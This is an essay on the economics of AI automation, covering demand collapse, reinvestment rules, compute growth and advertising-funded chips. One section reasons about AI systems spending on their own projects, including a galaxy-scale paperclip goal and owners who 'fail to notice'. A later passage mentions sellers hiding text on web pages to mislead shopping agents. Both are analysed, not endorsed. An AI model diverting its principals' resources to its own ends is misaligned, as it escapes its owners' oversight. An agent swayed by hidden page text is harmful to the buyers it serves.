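In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island where a hundred workers catch fish and pick coconuts with nets and ladders that belong to ten owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over both jobs, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. Total demand falls to 200 items a day, although the machines could supply 10,000.

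Imas then gives a numerical example of a larger economy. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive 40% and spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of each extra dollar. They also spend a baseline of 38 units whatever their income, so output is 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have much of what they want, so the baseline rises only to 40. The average share of each extra dollar spent drops to 0.235, and output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though machines have become far more productive.

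Owners would have no reason to prevent this. Their income in the example rises from 40 to about 50, because they now receive 95% of the smaller total. In general, according to *Beware profit driven automation that shrinks the economy*, owners who end up with everything gain as long as output falls by less than the workers' old share of it, which is 50% to 70% in most economies. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds that competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while the loss of that worker's spending is spread across all firms. With ten equal firms, each bears about a tenth of the damage it does, so they all automate even if they all foresee the harm.

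Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes the same idea as a spiral. Firms replace workers, household spending falls, profit margins shrink, and firms respond by replacing more workers. Whether the spiral runs out of control depends on how fast AI improves and spreads relative to how fast new kinds of work appear. Meanwhile, the usual statistics can look healthy. Chen calls the gap that opens when output grows faster than wages "Ghost GDP."

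Chen fairly describes the paper as a stress test, not a forecast. Its formula assumes that workers' and owners' spending rates add up to 100%, so if workers spend 90 cents of each dollar, owners spend 10. The paper's long-run evidence includes a 19% fall in labour's share of American income since 1960, most of which came before modern AI. Wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in occupations more exposed to AI, but they had also done so between 2015 and 2019, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant. Chen also acknowledges that falling prices would let people buy more with the same wages, and that governments could make up lost income.

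The deficient-demand argument fails if somebody else buys the goods, and owners could. A Slate Star Codex reader who signed as Graeme argued that a few million very rich people would still consume even if nearly everyone else became economically obsolete. In Imas's example, output returns to 100 if owners spend 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20. Imas thinks owners might well find new things to want, as people did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and partly for this reason considers an actual contraction unlikely. Most of the population could still be much worse off.

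Governments could also keep production tied to human wants by giving people money to spend. When a journalist asked in 1995 how an economy could flourish with penniless consumers, Moravec proposed taxing corporations and paying everyone social security for life, according to Elon University's record of the interview. Moravec had earlier cited the engineer James Albus's proposal to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industry.

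Many economic models avoid the problem without any government. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, explains that they treat each family as a single household that lives forever. Today's winners leave their wealth to their descendants, so the people whose jobs disappear inherit enough to buy what the machines make. *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, drops that assumption. Young people in this model save from their wages, so when automation lowers wages, they save less and the economy has less to invest. In one simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it began. A higher saving rate turns the loss into a lasting gain.

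Owners can also spend their money on more machines. The 48% fall in Imas's example assumes that they invest nothing. When Imas allows investment, it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than half to keep the economy at its old size. He considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear, and without them output falls to about 37. But a loop that grows by 58% a round would be such an investment. Owners could buy the unsold steel and use it to build robots, and the economy would recover even if jobless people still couldn't buy more.

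Ford answers that businesses invest only because they expect consumers to spend later, so without those consumers investment would dry up. In the discussion of his comment, one participant replied that robots need fuel and supplies whoever pays for them, and that these purchases still happen even if they are called intermediate. The way GDP is measured supports part of this reply. Statisticians leave out the steel that goes into a car, but they count as investment the machines that a firm buys and keeps.

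*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (Mao, 2025) instead argues that consumers have mattered because people were the ones who turned new products into further growth. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive by moving people around. Investment stops when it no longer earns a return, which in the past has happened when consumption lagged. On this view, if AI systems could do the inventing and spread the gains, firms could earn returns by selling mainly to one another. Mao's evidence is that AI has begun to invent things, which is far from showing that firms can prosper without consumers. The investment-led booms Mao cites, in the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all ended. *The Autofac Era*, an informal forecast of a largely automated economy, assumes that people will still drive all economic activity as consumers.

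Mao suggests a way to tell whether firms are managing without human customers or heading for the collapse that Ford fears. If household consumption shrank as a share of GDP while profits from sales between businesses rose, and growth stayed strong despite high unemployment, firms would be managing without human customers. In a collapse, those profits would not last.

### An AI with a project

So far all the buyers have been people, or firms and governments acting for them. Byrnes argues that AI systems able to do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies, could be buyers in their own right. He notes that when a human population grows, demand for almost everything grows along with production, because the new people are customers as well as workers. Humanity went from a few thousand individuals to eight billion with no outside customer. By this reasoning, a growing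 population of such AIs would also bring its own demand.

David Stinson objected in the comments that people can want things for reasons other than making money later, and asked how an AI would do that. Byrnes replied with two thought experiments. In the first, AIs want films, cars and smartphones just as people do, and their spending supports production just as human spending does. In the second, AIs want to complete ambitious projects, such as curing cancer or building quantum computers, as some people already do. Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, Blue Origin, and the economy would not collapse if everyone put their spare money into rockets instead of films. Byrnes concluded that an AI with a project and money to spend on it would sustain production as well as a person with one.

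Stinson answered that whether demand is final or intermediate depends on the buyer's intention, whatever the goods are. Bezos can spend his own money on rockets without expecting it back. If every large listed company announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would mark down the companies' value and the economy would collapse. An AI that manages a company's money is in the same position as the company. Either it seeks a return, and the proceeds go to the owners, or it follows preferences unconnected to theirs. Stinson wanted to see an argument that AI spending decisions would really be independent.

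Byrnes saw this as a dispute about accounting. Where slavery was legal, he argued, food for enslaved farm workers presumably counted as an intermediate good, like fuel for a tractor. If a new law had made them indentured servants, GDP would have jumped overnight, even though the workers kept eating the same food. In the same way, how statisticians classify an AI's purchases doesn't affect whether the factories get built.

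Byrnes is right that the label has no effect on whether machines can keep one another in business, as the steel and robot loop also shows. Stinson's objection still matters, because owners who can see their money going to a purpose they do not share will try to stop it. An AI's project can therefore be a lasting source of demand only if the owners approve of it, fail to notice it or have no claim on the money.

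The project's origin also matters. If a programmer gave an AI the goal of curing cancer, its purchases would still trace back to human wants, even with no human customer paying for them. In Byrnes's other example, an AI wants to build paperclip factories the size of a galaxy, and its purchases would trace back only to the AI itself. Alexander's mathematics charity falls between these cases, since it would start with a donor's wish but could go on spending long after the donor had died. Alexander reasoned that such an organisation would have influence only in proportion to its share of the money, perhaps 0.1%. That share would rise if the organisation's wealth grew faster than everyone else's.

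## How much machine output goes into making more machines

When robots and steel are used to make more robots and steel, the stock grows faster the more of the output its owner reinvests. Owners of chips, power stations and factories also choose how much to reinvest. Under economists' standard rule for how much a patient owner reinvests, the returns that automated production might bring would lead owners to put most of the output into new machines, even if people owned and directed every machine.

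### The saving rule

In the simplest model, output is proportional to capital, the stock of machines and buildings that produce things. One unit of capital becomes A units of goods by the end of the year, including what is left of the original unit. If A is 1.2, an owner who starts with 100 machines ends the year with the equivalent of 120. The owner consumes part of the 120 and uses the rest as next year's machines.

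How much to consume depends partly on patience, which economists express as a discount factor, β. At β = 0.96, a pleasure next year counts for 4% less than the same pleasure now. The choice also depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million.

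Such an owner does best by consuming the fraction 1 − β of the gross total every year. A unit saved now becomes 1.2 units next year, which count for 1.2 × 0.96 = 1.152 after discounting. Under logarithmic utility, the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to consumption, so saving more helps only until next year's consumption is 15.2% above this year's. Reinvesting 96% of the total makes capital and consumption grow at that rate. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in work on taxing an AI economy, derive the same rule for an AI system that owns capital and for a nonprofit that runs such a system for people's benefit.

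For each unit of capital, the owner consumes 0.04 × 1.2 = 0.048. Net output is 0.2, which leaves 0.152, or 76%, for additional machines. The share of all work that goes into making machines is higher, because worn-out machines also have to be replaced. If a tenth of them wear out each year, the stock produces 0.3 units per unit of capital, and 0.252 of that, or 84%, is machinery. In a model where the same machines make everything, roughly that share of computing power would go to designing chips, running chip factories and planning power stations.

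Today's investors reinvest far less than 76%, which the rule explains by their lower returns. At a net return of 5%, the same person with the same patience would reinvest only 16% of net output.

| Net return on machines | Share of net output reinvested, logarithmic utility | Share reinvested if owners are half as willing to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 56% | 28% |
| 20% | 76% | 37% |
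| 50% | 88% | 40% |

The last column uses a lower elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily people shift consumption to another year in exchange for a better return. Logarithmic utility sets it at 1. Korinek and Lockwood consider values below 1 the most realistic and use 0.5 as a standard figure, which raises the consumed share of gross resources from 4% to about 11%. At 0.5, people who expect to be much richer soon are less willing to go without now. Most of the net output then goes to consumption at every return in the table, so the claim that machines would mainly build machines depends heavily on how willing people are to delay consumption.

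Evidence on how owners behave points the other way. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets (2026)* estimates that an extra dollar of AI profit, once share prices reflect it, adds about 1.6 cents to household spending. If the return were 20% and owners consumed only 1.6% of their resources, 90% of net output would go into machines. The estimate is rough and divides households into just two groups.

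Saving could also change as income moves between people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages, so automation would raise saving by shifting income towards owners. But retirees hold much of the world's capital, and if they spent it down, saving would fall. Households might also save more if they expected their wealth to determine their later share of AI labour, the motive modelled in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025).

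Rapid growth alone would not show how much owners were reinvesting. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) expresses growth as the share of output invested times the yearly output of each unit of capital, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. In a published calibration by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth reaches 18% when 56% of gross output is invested, or 45% of what remains after replacing worn-out machines. Investing 25% of gross output would give the same growth if machines were nearly twice as productive and wore out half as fast. Latham-Proença has no credible estimate of how productive a fully automated stock of robots, mines and data centres would be.

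Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that saving 20% of output, an ordinary rate for a Western country, could produce growth of 30% a year if each new AI worker cost about $15,000 to build and machines wore out slowly. If they wore out at about 30% a year, the same growth would require saving about 40%. In either case, the number of machines would grow rapidly while people consumed more than half of output.

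### Consumption postponed and consumption that never comes

An owner who reinvests 76% of net output may still intend all of it for human use, with most machines serving people indirectly by making other machines. Under the logarithmic rule, consumption grows by 15.2% a year along with the machines and doubles about every five years. Discounted at the 20% return, the first year's consumption equals 4% of the owner's present resources, the second year's 3.84%, and so on. The first 17 years account for half, and the whole series adds up to 100%.

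Now suppose the owner wants 0.048 units a year and will never want more. A stock of 0.24 units would provide that forever, since 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048. The other 0.76 units will never be needed for consumption. If the owner keeps reinvesting anyway, each initial unit of capital will grow to about 29 units after 20 years, and less than 1% of them will be needed for the owner's consumption.

The two economies are indistinguishable in the first year, when both put 76% of net output into machines and people own and direct everything. They differ only later, as consumption grows as fast as the stock of machines in one and stays flat in the other. A single year's figures on how much compute goes into building more compute are therefore not enough to tell whether human wants still govern it.

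The rule also assumes an owner who lives forever. Real owners who reinvest until they die leave the decision to spend to their heirs, who may also keep reinvesting.

### Why growth could come to depend on compute

Output is not proportional to capital today. If a company keeps buying computers for the same number of staff, each new one adds less than the last. As returns fall, owners following the saving rule reinvest less. The model above describes an economy in which returns no longer fall, and Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how an economy could reach that point.

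Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can eventually replicate any kind of work and that the world's compute keeps growing without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand (or become infinitely valuable) if output is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. Energy production and delivery are likely bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

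Machines end up doing all kinds of bottleneck work. If people kept one kind to themselves, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the economy would gain more and more by putting some compute on it. People may go on doing the same work alongside the machines. In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = a(Q + H),

where Q is the world's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all human work, and a is the output from each unit of compute. Before this point people and machines multiply each other's productivity. Afterwards they simply add up. As Q grows, H matters less, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

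Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where Q is machine compute and H is the compute equivalent of human labour. If H is 8×10^24 FLOP/s, the central estimate for all human brains, labour would get half of all income when machines have as much compute as brains, 9% when they have ten times as much, and 1% when they have a hundred times as much. Replicating a job might take much more or much less compute than a brain uses, so these figures only indicate how fast the share would fall.

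Wages need not fall. A worker earns what the compute needed to do the same job would earn. Restrepo shows that total wages end up higher than before the change, at least if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, because a group of workers could otherwise do better by producing things the old way. But almost all additional income goes to the owners of compute, so their saving decisions would determine how much of the output people consume.

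Restrepo does not model those decisions. He takes the growth of compute as given, so his result does not show who pays for the new chips. But he does derive how a society should divide its compute between research and production when machines also do science. Suppose compute grows by 15% a year, people discount the future by 4% a year and have logarithmic utility, and each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard. His formula then puts 21% of compute into research. Output grows by 20% a year, because better technology makes every chip more productive.

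Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines multiply much faster than consumption, because machines can build machines without human help but making consumer goods also takes people. If the machines' share of income in consumer industries is one third, a thousandfold increase in machines raises consumption only tenfold. Owners would have postponed much consumption for a modest gain. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on a particular balance between labour and machines in those industries.

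Land and raw materials could also slow the process, as Korinek's earlier work on resource limits suggests, but Trammell and Korinek expect the effect to be small for a long time. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the ground as sunlight. If land's share stayed at 5%, a thousandfold increase in machines would cut output per machine by about 29%. Returns would fall slowly enough for reinvestment to continue through a very large expansion.

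### When machine income pays for further automation

Workers supply part of the money for investment, so automation that cuts their wages can reduce the funding for further automation, as in *Robots Are Us*. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without workers' money.

Edhan and Hellman's model has three sources of income: physical capital, human labour and "artificial labour", meaning machines that do the work of people but can be bought, owned and built by firms. The owners of each source save a fixed fraction of what it earns. Continued automation requires enough investment to replace worn-out machines, maintain the AI's capabilities and extend automation to new tasks. They call it "breakaway" when savings from capital and artificial-labour income alone can fund this investment.

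Automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output. In the invented example below, capital receives 35% of income throughout, and owners save 40% of the income from capital and artificial labour.

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Income of human workers | 50 | 34.3 |
| Income of capital and artificial labour | 50 | 63.7 |
| Saving out of that machine income | 20 | 25.5 |
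| Investment that continued automation requires | 24 | 25 |

Before the change, automation needs 4 units from workers' savings. Afterwards it needs none, although the economy is slightly smaller. Income has moved from workers to the owners of machines, who save and reinvest it.

Breakaway may not last, because the extra saving has to cover the cost of each further advance in automation, and that cost rises. In Edhan and Hellman's benchmark, automating a given share of all tasks costs five times as much when a tenth of tasks still need people as when half do. Spending on automation grows more slowly if the required pace also declines.

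Breakaway also does not have to impoverish workers. More artificial labour always adds to saving from machine income, but it lowers total labour income only if firms can easily substitute one kind of labour for the other. If capital's share is 35%, the elasticity of substitution must exceed about 2.9 for labour income to fall. At an elasticity of 2.9, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of artificial labour would lead firms to use about 2.9% less human labour relative to artificial labour.

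Edhan and Hellman assume that automation continues at a required pace, so they do not explain why anyone would pay for automation that reduces output. An individual firm might do so if it saved more in wages than it lost in sales. They also fix saving rates, whereas owners following the saving rule would adjust theirs as returns changed. Breakaway shows that owners could fund automation without workers' money. Whether they would want to depends on what they want the output for.

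### Whether people can want that much

Past spending on computers gives some reason to expect a ceiling on demand. Epoch AI notes that spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell back even though computers kept getting cheaper. Demand may have been saturated, since a second phone adds little for someone who can use only one at a time. Epoch AI expects AI to break this pattern if it can replace workers. American employers pay about 60% of GDP to labour, against 0.6% for computing hardware at the time of the comparison, so spending on compute could rise a hundredfold. But this argument is about how firms will produce things, not how much of their output households will want.

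If machines double and the population doesn't, each person has to want twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection seriously, but answer that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. World output is about $15,000 a person. If consumption rose in line with the 15.2% growth of the earlier example, each person would have about $1.5 million a year after 33 years, which is within the range of what rich people spend today. After 65 years, each person would have roughly $150 million a year, and few people alive today have ever consumed that much.

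New kinds of goods could raise the ceiling. Someone with plenty of food and a comfortable house might still want a cancer treatment designed for their particular tumour and tested first on a million simulated versions of it. This would take an enormous amount of computing for one patient. Medicine, entertainment and education could all become more elaborate in this way without anyone consuming more things.

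Demand could also move towards things that need hardly any computing. Trammell and Korinek expect people to go on wanting human childcare, athletes, artists and clergy. Latham-Proença cites Imas for a similar idea: if AI makes standard goods cheap, people may spend more on care, teaching and live performance because a particular person provides them. If a rich owner spent all their income on live music, the money would employ musicians but require little computing. The share of income that people consume could therefore stay high while the share of compute that serves consumption fell.

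It is less clear how much owners would save once they had enough. In standard theory people save only to consume later, so owners who care less about extra consumption have less reason to save. Trammell and Korinek find that this slows growth but does not stop it accelerating, as long as machines keep improving and the elasticity of substitution does not shrink towards zero. Saving would fall far enough to prevent runaway growth only if people lost interest in extra consumption faster and faster as they got richer.

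Korinek and Lockwood instead imagine a small group of owners who are "close to consumption-saturated" and reinvest nearly everything. These owners would have to value something besides consumption, such as status, control or a cause, or leave the reinvesting to managers or software that nobody tells to stop. They could equally give the surplus away or leave machines idle. Economic theory is little help in predicting which they would choose, because it usually assumes that people want wealth in order to spend it.

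### Competition as a reason to keep investing

Firms might keep investing even if no owner wanted the result. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues this by analogy with natural selection. Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep after wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes, so a firm that pays its investors nothing grows faster. Over time the market would fill with firms that had no effective owners or belonged to other firms, and demand would be "basically reduced to firms' investment demand". Pueyo thinks this investment "would serve no purpose" but would continue because firms that invested less would have shrunk or disappeared.

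The arithmetic supports this argument, but the process would be slow. Suppose every firm earns a 20% return, and ordinary firms pay out 4.8% of their capital each year, as the logarithmic rule implies. Ordinary firms then grow by 15.2% a year, while firms that pay out nothing grow by 20%. If the firms that pay out nothing start with 1% of all capital, they need about 113 years to reach half. If ordinary firms pay out enough to cover the heavier consumption in the last column of the first table, it takes about 41 years. Owners and governments would have decades to notice, although a firm that paid out nothing and also cut costs or made better decisions could reach half much sooner.

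There are also reasons why paying investors might not be a handicap. Pueyo assumes that firms depend on their own earnings for growth. If they can sell new shares, a firm with good prospects can pay dividends and raise the money again, and investors may prefer it to one that promises never to pay. Most firms also have shareholders who can vote for a payout. A single shareholder of a firm that pays nothing can raise cash by selling shares, but shareholders as a group cannot, because each sale takes as much cash from the buyer as it gives the seller. If wages were negligible and there were no transfers, people could consume more only if firms paid out more, which would give shareholders a strong reason to insist on it.

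Pueyo himself is unsure whether firms that each maximise their own growth would make the whole economy grow fastest, since each firm's sales depend on what others buy. If every firm expanded and few customers were left, returns might fall until expansion stopped being profitable. That danger is greatest early on. Chen points out that high-income households do a disproportionate share of the spending and that many of them hold the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI. Consumption could drop sharply before machine-building firms could sell enough to one another to make up for it.

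Those firms would escape the danger only if they could produce nearly everything they needed among themselves, in a closed production loop, and if Edhan and Hellman's condition also held, so that machine income covered the cost. Investment could then continue without rising consumption for as long as energy and materials allowed. American data-centre investment grew at an annual rate of more than 22% in the first quarter of 2026, but the companies behind it still expect paying customers.

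## Human attention as the thing machines compete for

Paying customers have limited waking hours, and investment cannot add to them. The investor Albert Wenger starts from this limit in The World After Capital's *Attention*. Sleep, meals and work use up most of a person's day, and total human attention will stop growing once the world's population peaks. The supply of posts, videos and products has no such limit, and AI makes many of them cheaper to produce. Companies compete for people's attention, and many make money by selling some of it to advertisers.

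### How attention pays for chips

When someone opens a video app, the company can show only a few of its millions of videos. A recommendation system picks a few hundred candidates. A larger model then estimates how likely the viewer is to finish, share or scroll past each one, and the app shows the videos with the best scores.

Auctions fill the advertising slots in between. A typical auction multiplies each advertiser's bid by the chance that the viewer will click. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and the system estimates a 1% chance that the viewer will click, while a bank bids $5 with a 0.3% chance. The shoe advert should earn 2 cents and the bank's 1.5 cents, so the viewer sees the shoe advert.

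Better predictions therefore earn money even if nobody spends another minute in the app. For a company with $100 billion in advertising income, 1% more clicks would be worth about $1 billion a year, enough to rent 38,000 H100s at $3 an hour. The models behind Instagram's feed are large transformers, the type of neural network that also powers chatbots, and Epoch AI calls them very effective at boosting engagement. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Outside estimates suggested that recommendation used half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. If it still did at the end of the year, it was using about as much compute as all of Anthropic. The share may have been lower by then, because Meta turned towards its most advanced models late that year.

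The research firm WARC expects advertisers to spend $1.34 trillion worldwide in 2026, 11.9% more than in 2025, according to invidis' *Market Research* (2026). Google's parent company Alphabet, Amazon and Meta should receive almost 60% of the spending outside China. The advertising group Dentsu predicts that algorithms will drive 75% of all advertising spending by 2028, according to MarkeZine's *2026年の世界広告費は5.0%成長へ、デジタルが全体の69%占める見通し* (2026).

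Advertising makes the computers behind online feeds depend on people, because a feed that nobody opens earns nothing from adverts, however many chips run it. The largest sellers of advertising are probably also using the income to develop AI, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Revenue Stands To Grow By 8.9% This Year*, so human attention helps to finance computing beyond the feeds themselves.

Chatbot companies have begun to sell their users' attention. ChatGPT has a tier with advertising, and adverts also appear in AI-written search summaries. WPP Media, another advertising group, expects these formats to bring in $5.1 billion in 2026, about $32 billion by 2028 and more than $100 billion by 2030, according to Engage's *Pubblicità*. These formats are so new that the forecasters had no past data. This year's $5.1 billion would rent about 190,000 H100s, a ninth of what OpenAI was using at the end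 of 2025, so chatbot companies still depend on subscribers, business customers and investors.

Companion chatbots depend on attention even more directly than search engines do. People use a search engine to get an answer, but they use a companion chatbot for company and conversation, so the time they spend with it is the product.

### How many chips advertising could support

A year's advertising spending divided by the yearly cost of renting an H100 gives a ceiling on the compute that advertising could pay for. The H100 index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* is at $2.82 an hour, averaged across many cloud providers with more weight on the largest. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise* put the rate just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. At $3, renting one H100 for a year costs 8,760 × $3 = $26,280, so the $1.34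 trillion spent on advertising in a year would rent 51 million of them. That is 1.6 times the stock of about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

The answer depends on which price and which count of advertising one uses. Dentsu, which counts 56 markets, forecasts $1.16 trillion for 2027 after growth of 6.3%, according to Sostav's *Реклама в соцсетях и на маркетплейсах станет главным драйвером мирового рынка*, which implies about $1.09 trillion for 2026. PQ Media includes other kinds of marketing and expects more than $2 trillion, as reported by McCormick (2026), in *From slowdown to surge*. List prices at the cloud companies are also well above the index. Nebius has charged $4.50 since October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance, according to Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New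 Oil?*

| Price of an H100-hour | Dentsu, $1.09 trillion | WARC, $1.34 trillion | PQ Media, $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (January 2026) | 62 million chips | 76 million | 114 million |
| $3.00 | 41 million | 51 million | 76 million |
| $4.50 (Nebius) | 28 million | 34 million | 51 million |
| $5.97 (Amazon) | 21 million | 26 million | 38 million |

WARC's total comes to about 3 cents per waking hour for each of the world's eight billion people, assuming 16 waking hours a day. At $3 a chip-hour, that buys 34 seconds on an H100.

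Actual use is far below the ceiling, since advertising money also pays for television programmes, journalists, sales staff and profits. If Google and Amazon each used as many chips for recommendation as Meta may have, which is a guess, the three companies would use about 3.5 million. Renting them would cost $91 billion, or 14% of the $660 billion that WARC expects the three to earn from advertising in 2026. If the whole industry spent the same share on compute, it could rent 7 million chips, less than a quarter of the mid-2026 stock. Companies that own their chips pay less than the rental price, so the true number could be somewhat higher.

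### What chip prices do to the ceiling

Advertising could pay for more computing power if chip prices fell. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI (2026). If rents fell at the same pace, $3 an hour would become $1.35 by 2028, and the $1.57 trillion of advertising spending that WARC forecasts for that year would rent 133 million H100-equivalents. But if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 210 million by mid-2028, and advertising could pay for at most 63% of it. On the same trends, that share would fall to about 9% by mid-2032, around the time machines pass human brains on the central estimate.

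In the long run, the share of computing power that advertising could support falls whenever spending on chips grows faster than spending on advertising. Cheaper chips do not prevent this, because they increase total computing power as well as the amount advertising could support. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while advertising grows by roughly 10%. If chip spending levelled off, the share would stop falling.

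In October 2026, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents were up 35% since January, and that even six-year-old A100 chips cost more than at the start of the year. Rising rents lower the ceiling on how many chips advertisers can afford. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* suggests that if one H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. At that price, the whole world's advertising budget would rent only 5.4 million chips. This is an extreme case, because salaries would fall if millions of such engineers appeared. Advertisers would keep the chips that make the most valuable predictions and lose the rest to companies that could earn more with them.

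Part of the advertising money comes from the AI boom. WARC credits corporate investment in AI with much of the market's strength, and technology and electronics companies are increasing their advertising faster than any other group, by 20.7%. Some of them are buying adverts for AI products from companies that spend the proceeds on AI chips. A slump in AI investment would lower the ceiling too.

People also pay directly for products that hold their attention, and the computing used per hour of attention can grow. A film generated for one viewer while they watch could use far more computing than a recorded one. Today, money limits this more than time does. An H100 devoted to one person for all their waking hours would cost $17,520 a year, more than the average output per person of about $15,000. If chips became a hundred times cheaper, this would cost $175 a year, and people might want several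 chips each.

### Work that needs no audience

A great deal of computing never competes for anyone's attention. Westenberg's examples include pharmaceutical companies modeling proteins, delivery companies planning routes and banks looking for fraud. A patient might spend a minute reading the label of a drug that took a million chip-hours to design. Such work still serves people, but the amount companies do depends on what customers will pay for the results and hardly at all on how many hours people have in a day.

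Moravec expected companies to style household robots to please their buyers. Very different robots would make the household robots, mine the materials and supply the energy, and these would be "molded by the constraints of the physical world rather than by human whim". If companies reinvest most of what they earn, these industrial robots could outnumber the ones people see, and fashion and advertising would have little effect on them.

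### Selling to software

AI agents are taking over some of the reading and choosing that people used to do. According to Sostav, Dentsu says consumers increasingly use AI to find information, compare products and choose brands, so advertisers have to look beyond search engines and social networks.

Someone who needs a washing machine might visit ten websites, see thirty adverts and buy a brand they recognise. Or they could ask an agent, which reads two hundred pages and gives them a shortlist of three. This saves the buyer a lot of time but uses much more compute. No person sees the adverts on the pages the agent reads, and advertisers will not knowingly pay to show them to software, so the websites lose income even though their information was useful.

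A manufacturer that wants to be on the shortlist has to get the agent to list its product. It can publish repair records, dimensions and prices in a form that software reads easily, or hide text on its page to mislead the agent. It can also pay the agent's developer for a place on the list, which would make the shortlist an advert.

Counts of automated web traffic are a poor measure of how often agents shop for people, because they also include search engines indexing pages, competitors copying prices and fraudsters faking clicks. OpenRouter's token counts are of little use here either, since most of its customers build software. Better measures would be the share of purchases an agent chose and how often a person looked at the choice before paying.

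When a software agent buys a washing machine for someone, the washing machine still goes to a person who wanted one and paid for it. Selling to software therefore weakens people's control over what agents choose before it weakens their control over the purpose agents serve. This would not hold for agents that spent their own money.

### If richer people prefer people

As standard goods get cheaper, spending may also shift from machines to what Imas's *What will be scarce?* calls "relational" goods, such as nursing, therapy and crafts, whose value depends partly on who provides them. The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, although Americans eat more. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which found that rising incomes explain more than three quarters of such shifts between industries and changing prices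 explain the rest.

Part of Imas's evidence comes from experiments. In one, with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others would be unable to get it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human but only 21% to one made by AI. Imas concludes that people see AI work as something that can always be reproduced. He also points to Starbucks, which decided that automating its cafes had been a mistake and is hiring more baristas per cafe.

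The art result is the most direct evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake, but art is an easy case because who made a picture has always affected its price. The experiment does not show whether patients would pay more for a human nurse if a robot did the job equally well.

If Imas is right, a smaller share of household spending will go to machine-made goods. Suppose a household's income doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. Its spending on machine-made goods rises from $60,000 to $80,000, and its spending on other people's work rises from $40,000 to $120,000. The share of its budget spent on machine-made goods falls from 60% to 40%. Another customer would have to pay for any increase in computing power beyond what the extra $20,000 covers.

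Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the growth survey, objects in the comments. He grants that the rich have probably always spent more than the poor on things made or done by people. But people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating new things to buy instead. If so, what billionaires buy today is a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy once they are as rich, just as a medieval lord's budget would be a poor guide to that of an American who earns $40,000.

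Imas's essay argues that relational work goes well beyond performance, since care, education, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also thinks factory goods displaced craftsmen because most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade ones, which would change as people got richer. This is a reasonable answer to the point about performers, but much care, education and hospitality work grew while machines could not do it, so its growth does not show what people would choose if they had the option.

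If Trammell's objection is right, wages will suffer, but machines are more likely to stay tied to human wants. Chips will keep having human customers if people keep spending their income on new machine-made goods.

Another commenter doubts that ordinary people, especially in the United States, would receive the gains. If most of the income went to a few owners, their time would limit how much human service they could use, because nobody can attend more than about 16 hours of concerts a day. Imas accepts that time sets some limit but expects demand for relational goods to keep growing over a very wide range.

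### Whether holding attention serves people's wants

People often spend time on things they do not value. Wenger distinguishes time from attention, which he defines as time plus intention. A parent can spend two hours with the family while everyone looks at their phones. A video app can easily measure those two hours, but not what anyone meant to do with them.

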